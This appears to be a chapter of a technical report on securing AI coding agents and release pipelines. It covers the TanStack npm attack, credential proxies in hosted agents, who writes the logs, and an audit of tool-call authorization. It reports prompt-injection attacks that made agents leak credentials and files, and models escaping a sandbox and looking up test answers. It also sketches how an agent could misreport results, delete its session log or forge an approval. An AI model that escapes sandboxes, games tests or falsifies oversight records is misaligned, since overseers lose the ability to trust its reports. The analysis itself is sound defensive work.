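The attestation in the table above contained a run number. Anyone who looked up that run on GitHub would have found that it had failed, and a failed release run should not have released anything. GitHub also showed the other run as failed.

The standard tools for checking SLSA provenance don't look this up. They can check that a package came from the expected builder, repository and workflow, but the malicious packages would have passed those checks. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published by failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes. TanStack had no alerts on its own releases and learned of the attack from an outside researcher, who posted a full analysis at about 19:50, roughly half an hour after the first malicious packages appeared.

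The alert compares npm's record of when a package arrived with GitHub's record of how the run ended. Neither record looks suspicious alone. The comparison has to happen after publication unless npm holds a new version until its run ends. In both runs, the packages arrived a few seconds before the run ended, so npm could not have checked the final status when it accepted them.

This signal is unreliable because the attackers produced it by accident, when their code broke TanStack's tests. TanStack considers this luck and thinks a more careful attacker could have kept publishing unnoticed for hours longer. GitHub records the run's status, but code inside the job can affect whether the tests pass, so an agent could still get its run marked successful. TanStack also suggests detecting packages published from an unexpected workflow step. That check could work even when every test passes, but it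 requires a trustworthy record of which step published them.

### Rebuilding by a separate party

A more direct check is to build the package again somewhere else. The rebuilder takes the source code listed in the attestation, builds it on isolated machines, and compares the result with the published package. The rebuilder shares no machines, stored files or tokens with the original pipeline, so a compromise of that pipeline doesn't affect the rebuild.

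The TanStack packages would have failed such a comparison badly. Kurmi set a clean version of one package beside a compromised one:

| | Clean version | Compromised version |
|---|---|---|
| Number of files | 101 | 124 |
| Unpacked size | 867,818 bytes | 3,209,621 bytes |

Most of the added size came from a file of about 2.3 MB, which was not on the package's list of files to include. A rebuild from TanStack's source would not have contained it.

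A smaller change would be harder to spot by eye, so rebuilders prefer to compare hashes. This requires a reproducible build, in which the same source always produces exactly the same file. If a build inserts the current time, for example, the hash is different every time, so a mismatch doesn't show that the package was tampered with. songmu warns that strict reproducibility is hard to achieve. If a project's build isn't reproducible, users can still install the rebuilder's copy instead of the original.

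Like Level 3, rebuilding does not detect malicious source code or an infected component that both builds download. In either case, the rebuilder will reproduce the bad package and the hashes will match. Rebuilding tests whether the package came from the source, so somebody still has to review the source.

For a company that uses coding agents, the rebuilder can serve as a second writer, a party that keeps its own record outside the agent's control. The company would rebuild the reviewed source on a machine that the agent can't write to, and release the package only if the two builds match. Nothing the agent did in the original build job could then make a tampered package pass. SLSA already allows a platform to create Level 2 provenance from a reproducible build done after the fact.

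Few users will rebuild everything they install. For the rest, SLSA describes a signed summary, in which a trusted verifier checks several kinds of evidence once and publishes its conclusion. Users who rely on the summary still need to know who can use the signing key, just as they did for the package, but the key is now the verifier's.

### Later changes by GitHub and npm

GitHub's July 2026 post *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* describes several changes relevant to the TanStack attack. In June, GitHub limited less trusted jobs' ability to alter stored files that release jobs later reuse. It also changed a default so that workflows no longer fetch outsiders' code in some risky situations unless the project opts out.

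The change most relevant to agents is staged publishing, an optional feature npm introduced in May. A build job can upload a new version, but the version stays unavailable until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. The authority to release a package therefore stays with a person rather than with a credential in the job. With staged publishing, hostile code in TanStack's release job could still have uploaded 84 packages, but a maintainer would have had to approve them before release. The protection depends on what the maintainer checks, because the packages' attestations would still have been valid.

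Other changes limit the damage after a malicious release. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that npm would stop running packages' installation scripts by default, which removes a common way for malware to start. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating a project's components, now waits at least three days before proposing a new version, except for security updates. Outside researchers caught the TanStack packages in about half an hour, well within that delay.

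More malicious packages with valid attestations have appeared since May. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten malicious versions of another package in August, all with valid provenance. In September, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) described another compromised package with valid trusted-publishing provenance.

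In the autumn, npm narrowed what its credentials allow. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) describes tokens that let a job stage a version but not publish it. These tokens can still make other changes, such as which version carries the "latest" label, so GitHub advises protecting them like any other token with write access. GitHub's *Opt-in dist-tag permissions for npm trusted publishing* (2026) describes a similar limit for trusted publishing, where control of those labels is now a separate permission that is off by default. Smith's *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations* (2026) reports that a new trusted-publishing setup now expires if nobody successfully publishes with it within 48 hours.

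Other toolmakers are adding similar controls. According to *This Week in Package Management* (Nesbitt, 2026), the package tool vlt added staged publishing in late November, and the workflow checker zizmor began flagging projects that opt out of GitHub's safer default.

Starting in January 2027, GitHub plans to block direct publishing with stored tokens that bypass two-factor authentication. The restriction doesn't cover trusted publishing, the source of the short-lived token that TanStack's attackers used.

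## Two hosted coding agents that keep credentials outside the sandbox

TanStack's tests could obtain a publishing token because they ran in the same job as the publishing step. Two hosted coding agents from 2026 separate the agent's commands from the credentials. Anthropic's Managed Agents, in public beta since April, runs customers' agents on Anthropic's infrastructure. GitHub Agentic Workflows runs a coding agent inside a GitHub Actions job, and GitHub published its security design in March. Both products let the model run shell commands, so their protection depends on what those commands can read, change or cause.

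### Isolation underneath the shell

A JavaScript compartment can't confine shell commands, so hosted services enforce the boundary beneath the shell, in the operating system. A program written in any language must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, before it can open a file or a network connection.

The usual boundary is a container. The kernel gives the programs in a container their own set of files, processes and network connections, but they share that kernel with the rest of the machine, so a flaw in it could let them out. A virtual machine is a stronger boundary because it has its own kernel, but it takes longer to start. gVisor falls between the two. It intercepts a container's system calls and handles them itself, so most of them never reach the machine's kernel.

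The security firm Pluto Security ran test commands inside Managed Agents in April 2026 and found that it used gVisor. The commands ran as root, the account with full power over a machine. The firm considered this a deliberate choice, since gVisor confines root's power to the sandbox. GitHub Actions gives each job a virtual machine, and GitHub Agentic Workflows runs several containers inside that machine.

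### From one container to three parts

Anthropic's first version put the harness, the sandbox and the session log in a single container. This was simple to build, but if the container failed, the session was lost. To find out why a session had stalled, an engineer had to open a shell in a container that often held the customer's data.

The container also held the credentials, so an attacker only had to use a prompt injection to get Claude to read its own environment. Anthropic notes that an attacker with those tokens could start new, unrestricted sessions and delegate work to them. The log of the agent's actions was in the same container where its commands ran.

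The redesign separates the harness, the sandbox and the session log. The harness now runs outside the container and calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending a name and an input and getting text back. If the sandbox fails, the harness reports a failed tool call to Claude and can start a new sandbox. The session log is an append-only record kept outside both. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event.

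Anthropic presents much of this as a gain in reliability and speed. The model no longer waits for a container before starting work, which cut the median wait for the first output by about 60%. The split also matters for oversight, because code in the sandbox can no longer access the stored log directly. A doctored test program could still print a false "212 passed", which would be recorded in the log as part of its output.

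### Why Anthropic did not rely on narrow tokens

Anthropic could have left the tokens in the container and limited what each one permitted. It calls this narrow scoping "an obvious mitigation", but objects that the approach relies on an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token, and that Claude keeps getting more capable. A scope limits what Miller and Shapiro call permission, but the danger comes from what they call authority, so whoever sets the scope has to foresee every use of the permission, including uses that combine it with other tools.

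Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives some reasons for this caution. Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, and have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a prompt that asked it to send cloud credentials from the employee's computer to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The exercise tested only one prompt. Because the prompt came from the user, Claude had little reason to be suspicious, and better training might not have helped much. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access would have stopped the attack.

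Scopes can also be too coarse to separate reading from writing. Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub* tells customers to give a GitHub token the minimum permissions, but it lists the same scope for copying a private repository as for proposing changes to it. If a customer uses that kind of token for an agent that only reads code, the agent also gets permission to write. GitHub also offers fine-grained tokens that separate read and write permissions.

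Narrow scopes are useful even when the token is kept outside the sandbox, because they limit what the agent can do with it. But the vault that stores customers' credentials doesn't narrow their scopes. hi120ki's *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?* gives the example of a Slack token that can read channels and post messages. The vault can't make the token read-only, so the customer has to request a narrower one from Slack or block the tool that posts messages.

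### One tool call, from the model to GitHub

Managed Agents reaches many outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for connecting AI agents to tools. A service, or someone acting for it, runs an MCP server that offers a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the inputs it accepts. To use a tool, the agent's software sends the server a short structured message. A simplified call to open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a change into a project, might look like this:

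```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_pull_request",
    "arguments": {
      "title": "Fix date handling",
      "body": "All 212 tests pass."
    }
  }
}
```

The message contains no password or token, so something else has to prove to GitHub that the request is allowed. In Managed Agents, that is the job of a credential proxy and a vault. Suppose a developer named Alice has stored a GitHub token in a vault, and her company has attached the vault to the session:

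| Step | What happens | Who holds which secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude produces the call as text | Claude holds none |
| 2 | The harness sends the call to the proxy | A token identifies the session, but the harness has no GitHub credential |
| 3 | The proxy looks up the credential for GitHub's MCP server | The vault holds Alice's token and releases it to the proxy |
| 4 | The proxy sends the call to GitHub's server | The proxy and GitHub's server have Alice's token |
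| 5 | GitHub opens the pull request, and the result returns to the harness | Claude and the harness still have no GitHub credential |

According to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, customers can write secrets to a vault but can't read them back. The service periodically rechecks the vault during a session, so a customer can withdraw a credential without stopping the agent. This works much like the forwarder that Redell described in 1974.

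Pluto Security's tests support the main claim. The firm reports that vault secrets never entered the sandbox and that the agent couldn't list what was in the vault. The firm did find another credential in the sandbox, a signed token that lets the sandbox use the proxy for outgoing traffic. Any program in the sandbox could read this token, which contained the organization's identifier and a list of every address the agent was allowed to reach. The list included six addresses that the firm hadn't configured, all six for Anthropic's operations.

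A thief could do little with this token, because the proxy rejected it when Pluto Security tried to use it from a different container. The firm also found no way around the proxy, since the sandbox had no other route to the internet. Tying a token to the place where it is used removes much of the danger of copying, which was the main weakness of capabilities represented as text.

### Placeholders for command-line programs

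Many command-line programs don't use MCP and instead read an API key from an environment variable, a named piece of text that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. For these programs, the vault puts a meaningless placeholder in the variable. When a program sends a request containing the placeholder to an approved address, a proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real key. OpenAI describes the same arrangement for its hosted sandboxes.

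Customers can choose which addresses receive the real key and whether the proxy inserts it only in a request's headers or also in the body. Anthropic considers headers alone safer because agents often assemble the body from the content they are working with.

The placeholder method fails when a program needs to calculate something from the secret. For some services, the program uses a key to compute a signature for each request and sends only the signature. If the program has a placeholder instead of the key, it computes the wrong signature and the service rejects the request. A key for signing an agent's log has the same problem. Swapping in the real key as the log leaves the sandbox wouldn't correct the signature, so to protect the key, a company would need a signing service outside the sandbox and a rule about what that service will sign.

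Replacement also works only on outgoing traffic. If a program uses a stored secret to request a temporary token, the token arrives in the sandbox in plain text. TanStack's release job similarly exchanged one credential for another that could perform the release. Anthropic advises customers to make such exchanges themselves and put the resulting token in the vault.

### Where the Git token is kept

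It is harder to tell how Managed Agents protects the token for Git, the program developers use to record changes and exchange them with a host such as GitHub. Anthropic's original post gives Git as an example of bundling access with a resource instead of keeping the credential in a vault. When a sandbox starts, the service uses the repository's token to copy the repository, then wires the token into the local Git remote, the setting for where Git sends changes. The agent can then send and receive changes without handling the token.

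That description leaves open whether the agent *could* handle the token. If the service wrote the token into the remote's address, any command in the sandbox could read it from a settings file. *Accessing GitHub* explains how to supply and replace the token, but not where it is kept while the agent runs.

Other descriptions suggest a safer arrangement. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (June 2026) lists GitHub repositories among the resources whose tokens stay in a separate vault until a proxy fetches them. *Managed Agents*, a developer reference that circulates as a third-party copy and appears to come from Anthropic, gives the most explicit account. It describes a Git proxy on Anthropic's side that adds the token after a request has left the sandbox, so code in the container can't read it. Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* describes the same protection for a related product.

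Together, these sources make it likely that the Git token stays outside the sandbox, but none confirms it independently. Pluto Security's published tests covered vault secrets but not the Git token, and hi120ki repeated Anthropic's original description without testing it.

Even if the token is fully hidden, any code in the sandbox can send changes to the repository within the token's permissions. A company that relies on project history as evidence of who changed what therefore needs rules on GitHub, such as required reviews, that the agent's token can't override.

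### GitHub's assumption that the agent will misbehave

GitHub's *Under the hood* describes how Agentic Workflows divides a GitHub Actions job, whose parts normally have the same permissions. GitHub designed it on the assumption that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, communicate through unintended channels, and misuse the intended ones.

The agent runs in its own container, and other containers control its connections:

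| Container | What it does | Credentials it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Runs the coding agent and its commands | No write access to GitHub and no model key |
| Firewall | Limits which internet addresses the agent can reach | None |
| MCP gateway | Starts the MCP servers and passes tool calls to them | Credentials for the MCP servers |
| API proxy | Passes the agent's requests to the language model | The key for the model provider |

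In GitHub's arrangement, the agent's container also holds the harness, the program that calls the model, such as Claude Code or GitHub Copilot's command-line tool. In Managed Agents, the harness runs outside the sandbox. GitHub's arrangement lets people use existing coding agents with few changes, but the harness then shares a container with the commands it is supposed to record.

GitHub wanted agents to have no access to secrets, but it acknowledges a "fundamental trade-off between security and utility". Coding agents need compilers, scripts and many other tools. Installing them in the agent's container would repeat setup work the job has already done, and the firewall would have to allow more addresses for downloads. GitHub instead gives the agent a read-only view of the virtual machine's existing files and covers selected folders with empty ones. It starts the agent with this view as its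 whole file system.

Making a file read-only prevents changes but doesn't stop the agent from reading it. Secrets are therefore hidden only in the folders that are covered, and a credential left in another folder would remain visible. GitHub's *Security Architecture* also describes a mode that leaves the home and temporary folders writable, because many coding agents break without broad access to the machine.

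GitHub excludes covert channels from its threat model. Its *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft from October, makes an exception to the ban on secrets by allowing the agent a read-only GitHub token.

### Staged writes

An agent without write access still has to produce something, such as a comment or a pull request. GitHub handles this with staged writes: the agent submits a request, and a separate job decides after the agent has exited whether to carry it out. The pull request from the earlier example would go through these steps:

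1. The agent calls a tool named `create_pull_request`. The server behind it checks the format and adds the request to a file. It doesn't contact GitHub.
2. The agent finishes, and its job uploads the file to storage managed by GitHub.
3. Another job gives the file and the agent's code changes to a second AI model, which looks for leaked secrets and malicious code. If it reports a threat, the workflow stops.
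4. A job with write access checks the request against the workflow author's settings, such as a maximum of three pull requests per run. It removes suspicious content and confirms that the target repository is allowed.
5. If every check passes, that job opens the pull request.

Most of these checks follow fixed rules, so persuasive text can't change a limit of three. The model in step 3 is easier to mislead because it reads text the agent wrote and, by default, uses the same AI engine as the agent. However, it has no write access, so an attacker who misled it would still have to get past the fixed checks.

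Staging also means that the agent's transcript can contain a "success" for a request that was never carried out. In the specification's example, the server returns "success" as soon as it has saved a request, before anything has happened on GitHub, and a later job may still reject the request. A reviewer who wants to know whether the pull request exists has to check GitHub or the record of the later job.

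The job with write access can also become a confused deputy. The agent can write to the project's folder, and a program with a GitHub token may later send changes from there. According to the specification, this program could choose a directory that the agent had set up to look like a different repository. The program would then resemble Hardy's compiler, which also acted on a name supplied by someone with less authority. To reduce the risk, GitHub consults a list of repositories fixed before the agent starts, and checks the target against the allowed repositories before sending anything.

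### Who writes the logs

The two services divide the work of recording quite differently:

| Event | Managed Agents | GitHub Agentic Workflows |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the model | The harness writes it to the session log | The API proxy records details of the request and response |
| Tool call | The harness writes the call and its result to the session log | The MCP gateway and the MCP servers record it |
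| Network connection | Not one of the events Anthropic lists for the session log | The firewall records the destination |
| Activity inside the sandbox | The session log has only what the tool returns | Extra instrumentation records some sensitive actions, such as reading environment variables |

Anthropic's session log gives a reviewer one ordered account of the whole run, and neither the model nor the sandbox writes it directly. But because only the harness writes the log, any event it fails to record will be missing.

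The log also can't show what a program did between starting and returning its output. hi120ki gives the example of an agent that installs a malicious package by mistake. The log would include the installation command, but not the processes the package started or the files it opened. Customers can't add their own monitoring because the sandbox runs on Anthropic's machines. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes an alternative in which the customer runs the sandbox and Anthropic still runs the harness. The customer's monitoring can then keep a second record. Isolation also limits monitoring in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, where customers' security software can't see inside the virtual machine that contains the agent's code.

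An append-only log can still be deleted. Pluto Security found that the API can either archive a session, which keeps its history, or permanently delete it. An organization's API key controls all of the organization's sessions. If a customer leaves that key somewhere the agent can read it, such as a file in the sandbox, the agent may be able to delete the record of its own work. The firm recommends keeping archives and restricting who can delete sessions.

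GitHub's records come from several places, so a reviewer can compare them. If the firewall recorded a connection that matches nothing in the agent's transcript, the transcript is probably incomplete. The instrumentation inside the agent's container is less trustworthy than the firewall's record because it runs alongside the agent's commands. GitHub warns that the API proxy doesn't authenticate different callers inside the container, so an entry in the proxy's record shows that something in the container contacted the model, but not which program.

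Before uploading these records, GitHub scans them and masks any secrets it finds, so the uploaded log can legitimately differ from the original. A hash or signature meant to protect the uploaded version has to be created after the masking. Until the upload, the files are in a folder inside the temporary folder, part of which the agent may be able to write to. Anyone who relies on them as evidence should confirm that the agent couldn't change them before the upload.

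### Using a credential without reading it

A proxy keeps a credential secret but still adds it to the agent's requests. Suppose three tests failed and the agent opens the pull request with the text "All 212 tests pass." The harness accurately records the call, the proxy adds Alice's token, and GitHub attributes the pull request to Alice's account. This is laundering, because a reviewer sees the agent's false statement under Alice's name, even though nobody stole anything and every system worked correctly.

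Pluto Security similarly describes the remaining danger as misuse of the permissions the agent already has, and reasonably considers this much easier to contain than theft. A stolen token works anywhere until somebody revokes it, while an agent behind a proxy can use the credential only through the proxy and only while its session has access. Such limits help less with records, because a single misleading entry may be all the agent needs.

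The same problem affects lists of approved internet addresses. An outside researcher found that hidden instructions could make Claude Cowork send a user's files to someone else's Anthropic account through an approved address. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only the session's own token. It now treats an approved address as a grant of capability, because the address gives the agent access to everything the service there can do. Anthropic also warns that when a malicious tool result leads an agent to leak data, the log records only a successful, authorized call.

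The person who starts a session can also misuse a credential. Vaults in Managed Agents belong to a shared workspace, and anyone with API access to the workspace can attach any of its vaults to a session. hi120ki describes how Bob could start a session with Alice's vault and use her access to Notion, a service for shared documents. Notion would receive a request with Alice's token, so its records would presumably name her. The company couldn't trace the request to Bob from the session log unless it also recorded who started the session. hi120ki proposes an interface that identifies each user and attaches only that user's vault.

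Staging lets GitHub stop a bad request, but the fixed checks cover only form, quantity and destination. The specification acknowledges that an agent can still produce plausible but inappropriate content within its limits. It also requires anything the workflow creates to carry information about its origin, usually a footer with a link to the run. Investigators can use the link to see which workflow produced a pull request, but it doesn't make the pull request's text any more reliable.

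Read access can also cause harm when an agent can post in public. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that a crafted public message could make a workflow publish private content, and that the researchers who found the flaw recommended limiting what agents can read and post. GitHub's October specification restricts flows from private repositories to public places by default, although it doesn't mention this incident. Workflow authors can use the filter described in GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* to limit an agent to named repositories and trusted authors. The filter can only narrow the access the workflow's tokens already provide.

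Stopping the false pull request would require a check on the call's contents, or a person who compares the pull request's text with the test results. Managed Agents asks for human approval before it uses an MCP tool, unless the customer changes this default, but it runs its built-in tools without asking. Anthropic's experience with Claude Code suggests that people may not review such requests carefully. Claude Code users accepted about 93% of permission requests, and paid less attention to each one as the number of requests grew.

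## Checking what each tool call asks for

Many companies build their own agents instead of renting hosted ones. They usually start from a framework, a software library that calls the model, reads the tool calls in its output, and runs the matching functions. The framework therefore does much of a harness's work, including controlling what happens between the model's request for a refund and the refund itself.

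*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, June 2026) examined the public source code of three packages for building agents: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent can use. By default, none checks whether the values in a call, such as the amount of a refund or the account that receives it, are authorized.

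The paper calls choosing the tools "capability gating". It uses "capability" more loosely than capability security does, where a capability is a reference to one particular thing. An agent with a refund tool still names the destination as text, and the application's payment key supplies the permission, so naming and permission are separate, as they were for Hardy's compiler.

### What the frameworks do with a call

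LangChain turns the model's output into a tool name and inputs, looks up the name in a table, and runs the matching function. Before running the function, it usually checks the form of the inputs, for example that an account is text and an amount is a number. Developers can attach callbacks, which are functions that the framework notifies about each call, but the framework doesn't block a call because of what a callback returns.

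LlamaIndex works nearly the same way. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex reports this to the model but doesn't raise a security alert. With the Stripe toolkit, the developer lists the allowed actions and supplies a key with limited permissions. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards any amount, currency or customer in the model's call.

*Delegation Without Trust* supports the finding for LangGraph. Its two authors ran a real LangGraph program with a scripted agent in place of the model, and calls outside the agent's task went through. They also inspected the code of two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found no built-in authorization there either. Their employer sells a remedy, so they have an interest in finding a gap. But the source code is public, and LangChain's documents describe much the same division of work.

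Mellafe Zuvic doesn't call the gap a vulnerability. The audit covered specific versions of public code, tested no live service, and left out the server that Stripe runs for agents.

### One payout call, handled two ways

Suppose an online shop's agent answers email and can change the bank account that receives the shop's earnings. An attacker emails what looks like a routine finance request to change the account. The model complies and produces a call to `update_payout_account` with the account `acct_ATTACKER_999`.

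Mellafe Zuvic tested this call with real LangChain tools and a mock payment system. The model's output was fixed in advance so that both runs started from an identical call. One run used LangChain's default dispatch, and the other sent the call through ScopeGate, a program that Mellafe Zuvic wrote to check calls before they run:

| | Default dispatch | ScopeGate |
|---|---|---|
| May the agent use this tool? | Yes | Yes |
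| Is this account on the shop's verified list? | Not checked | No, only `acct_MERCHANT_001` is |
| Result | The payout account changes | The tool never runs |

Checking the form of the input doesn't help here, because the attacker's account number is valid text. A companion test with LlamaIndex reproduced the default result.

### ScopeGate's five stages

ScopeGate sits between the model and the tools. It compares each call with a policy that the operator has written, and no language model takes part in the decision. The stages run in order:

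1. **Scope:** the tool must appear in the policy. A misspelled or newly discovered tool is refused.
2. **Authorization:** each restricted input must have a value from its approved list. The attacker's account fails here.
3. **Money ceiling:** for payments and refunds, the amount must be an ordinary number between zero and the operator's limit.
4. **Idempotency:** some tools require a key that identifies the request, so that a receiving service can recognize a repeat. The key must come from trusted software rather than the model.
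5. **Default deny:** ScopeGate allows a call only if it has passed every other stage. Any error counts as a refusal.

The third stage is stricter than may seem necessary because an early version had a bug. Computers use a special value, NaN ("not a number"), for undefined results. Checking whether NaN is greater than a number always gives "false", so a rule that refuses amounts greater than the limit lets NaN through. ScopeGate now accepts an amount only if a check confirms that it is within range, so it refuses NaN.

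### Why the policy can't come from the model

ScopeGate compares the account in the model's call with a verified list that an injected email can't change, even if the email changes the call. This check works only if the list comes from a source the model can't influence. If the model could propose its own permissions for each task, an email that corrupted the call could corrupt them too.

Mellafe Zuvic also applies this rule to every earlier step. Suppose the shop had asked an agent last month to collect its suppliers' account numbers from old emails, and an employee had loaded the result into the verified list. If an attacker had planted an account number in one of those emails, it would now pass the second stage even with ScopeGate working correctly, because it would be on the list. The rule therefore excludes model output from the policy, even when someone prepares the policy offline.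 The policy also must not change during a conversation.

This is harder to ensure for a coding agent than for one that answers email. The audit assumes that the attacker controls text but can't modify the framework, the tools or the policy. An agent that can run shell commands might be able to edit a policy file stored beside its code. If it can read the payment key, it can bypass ScopeGate and contact Stripe directly. ScopeGate can run inside the application, as it did in the tests, or in a separate gateway that all traffic has to pass through. A gateway that also holds the key would be much safer for an agent with a shell.

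### What the tests found

In the main test, Mellafe Zuvic prepared 48 unauthorized calls designed to evade the checks, including some with altered spellings, inputs of the wrong type, strange amounts and missing keys. ScopeGate allowed none of them.

Another test used a language model, GLM-5.2, as an attacker. It had 40 attempts and saw ScopeGate's reason for each refusal. It produced 29 unauthorized calls, 9 malformed ones and 2 legitimate ones. ScopeGate refused all the unauthorized calls and allowed both legitimate ones.

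These zeros are not very surprising, because an account is either on a list or not, and the attacker could not change the list. The tests are better evidence that the program applies its rules correctly than that a real company could write good rules. Mellafe Zuvic designed both the program and the tests, used only mock payments, and warns that the results cover one attacker with a limited budget. Longer attacks and attempts to corrupt the policy through other agents remain untested.

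There is also little evidence on how often ScopeGate would refuse legitimate calls. It allowed all 10 in a separate check. But if it wrongly refused a fifth of a company's legitimate calls, it would still allow all 10 in a random sample about 11% of the time.

### Attempts and breaches

The paper also reports how often models attempt unauthorized calls, a measure it misleadingly calls "attack success rate". An attack counts as a success if the model issues the unauthorized call or reveals a planted marker, even though the test environment prevents any real effect.

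The average rate was 60% across 12 cheaper models, of the sort a company might use for large volumes of routine work, and 19% across 15 flagship models. Rates varied widely within the groups. `gpt-4o-mini` made the attempt every time, and `gemini-3.1-pro-preview` never did. The source for these averages does not include a confidence interval for the difference.

The wording of the injected instructions also mattered a great deal. Mellafe Zuvic compared crude instructions with ones that presented the same action as a necessary part of the user's task. The second wording raised the rate from 0% to 57% for `gemma-3-12b-it` and from 3% to 46% for `mistral-large`. These comparisons used one author's collection of attacks, delivered in one way, in single-turn conversations.

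A high attempt rate leads to a high breach rate only if the software carries out the model's tool calls. In a payment test, `glm-4.5-air` and `gpt-4o-mini` each attempted the unauthorized payout in 10 of 10 trials, and ScopeGate refused every attempt. Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, gave the same result in a similar test. No payout changed, even though the models failed every time to judge what they were allowed to do. With default dispatch, the same attempts would have gone through if the key permitted them.

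### Authorized values in the wrong situation

ScopeGate's policy lists values, but whether a call is authorized often depends on circumstances. Siu and colleagues give the example of a command to delete a file, which can be a cleanup the user requested or sabotage requested by a stranger. They argue that a system has to consider four things to tell these apart: where the instruction came from, whether the agent is pursuing an objective the user authorized, whether the action serves that objective, and whether information is going only where it is allowed to go. They don't claim that anyone can determine these perfectly.

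Suppose the shop has two verified accounts, one of which it rarely uses. An email containing injected instructions could get the agent to switch payouts to the rarely used account. ScopeGate would allow the switch because both accounts are on the list.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, also argues for deciding whether to allow each tool call rather than granting broad permission at the start. It proposes combining a record of who delegated which authority with a record of where the content behind the call came from. In the payout example, the software could then detect that the request to switch accounts came from an email and not from the shop's owner.

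They also identify limiting the combined effect of many calls as a major unsolved problem. If the ceiling on a refund is $500, an agent could issue 20 separate refunds of $490 and pay out $9,800. Each refund is under the ceiling, and the idempotency stage doesn't stop them because they are different requests. The published version of ScopeGate's decision procedure keeps no running total. An operator could add one, but would need to store it somewhere the agent can't reset it.

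### Why framework makers leave this to developers

LangChain is open about where its responsibility ends. In its *Security policy*, LangChain tells developers to assume that a model may use a credential in any way the credential permits, so a model with a database password that allows deletion may delete data. The company does not accept vulnerability reports about prompt injection unless an attacker uses it to exploit a flaw in the framework's own code. Microsoft, whose Agent Framework was not part of the audit, likewise makes developers responsible for validating inputs and configuring tools.

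Only an application's developer knows which bank accounts belong to a particular shop and how large a refund the shop considers normal. Without that information, a framework's makers could only write a generic rule, which would block legitimate work in one application and allow theft in another.

Although a framework can't supply the policy, it doesn't have to run a payment tool without one. LangChain could refuse to run any tool marked as having side effects until the developer supplies a rule for it, even one that allows everything. This would slow prototyping and probably annoy many developers, some of whom would allow everything just to make the error go away, but it would at least make the choice visible in the application's code.

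LangChain's *Human-in-the-Loop* describes an optional component that pauses selected tool calls for a person to approve, edit or reject. In recent versions, a developer can add a test of the call's inputs so that, for example, small refunds run immediately and large ones wait for a person.

The component runs its test once before the agent pauses and again when it resumes. If the test flags a call for review the first time but not the second, the software ignores the reviewer's answer, even a rejection, and runs the tool. A company could then have a record of a rejected action that actually happened. LangChain warns developers that the test must give the same result both times. The safest approach is to make the test depend only on the call itself.

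Stripe offers several controls outside the toolkit that Mellafe Zuvic audited. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* recommends giving agents keys with limited permissions, such as a key that can only read disputes. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes the company's hosted server, which requires human confirmation to create a refund or send money. Stripe also tells users to turn on tool approval in the software that connects to the server.

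A list of available tools can reveal very little about what an agent can do. On the same server, for example, the `stripe_api_write` tool can create, change or delete many kinds of data, from customer records to invoices. What an agent can do with it depends on the key's permissions, the inputs, and which operations need a person's approval.

### Tokens that pass through an intermediary

A tool call often passes through an MCP server before it reaches the service that acts on it. That server may hold its own permissions, so it can become a confused deputy. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes one way this can happen during login. The server may use a single identity with an outside service, whichever client application is connected to the server. Once a user has consented to that identity, the outside service may skip its consent screen the next time. An attacker with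 a different client can then use that earlier consent to gain access as the user. To prevent this, the server must ask the user to approve each client separately before it contacts the outside service.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) treats token passthrough as a different problem and forbids it. An access token normally has an intended audience, the service that should accept it. In token passthrough, an MCP server accepts a client's token without checking that the token was meant for it, then forwards the token to another service. The server must reject tokens meant for anyone else and use a separate token when it calls another service.

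Part of the reason concerns records. Suppose Alice's agent and Bob's agent both use the same MCP server to reach a document service:

| | Server forwards the client's token | Server uses its own token |
|---|---|---|
| MCP server's log | May be unable to tell the two agents apart | Can link each request to the client that sent it |
| Document service's log | May attribute the request to somebody other than the server that sent it | Names the MCP server |

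With forwarded tokens, both logs may mislead an investigator even though nobody altered them. With separate tokens, the document service's log identifies the right sender, but it may not show whether Alice's or Bob's agent prompted the request. The investigator needs the MCP server's log for that, so the operator has to prevent the agents from accessing it.

Broad permissions can make a log less useful too. If a token covers every operation on every file, a reader can't tell from the permission logged with each request what the user meant to allow. The Model Context Protocol recommends starting with a few low-risk permissions and logging each request for additional ones. It also warns against the common mistake of relying on the permissions claimed in a token without further checks on the server. A token that permits "write to files" has the same weakness as a refund tool without a policy,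 because it doesn't specify which file or what to write.

### A tool that records approvals

Mellafe Zuvic tested payments and refunds, and nobody in the audit tried to forge oversight records such as logs or approvals. The difference between having access to a tool and being authorized to make a particular call also applies to records, but checking the inputs helps less there.

Suppose a company gives its coding agent a tool that records approvals, and the agent makes this call:

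```text
record_approval(
  change = "fix-date-handling",
  approver = "alice",
  decision = "approved"
)
```

The agent is allowed to use the tool, and every input has the right form. The company could add a gate like ScopeGate that accepts only the names of authorized reviewers. Alice is one of them, so the call would still pass and the log would show her approval, even though she may never have seen the change.

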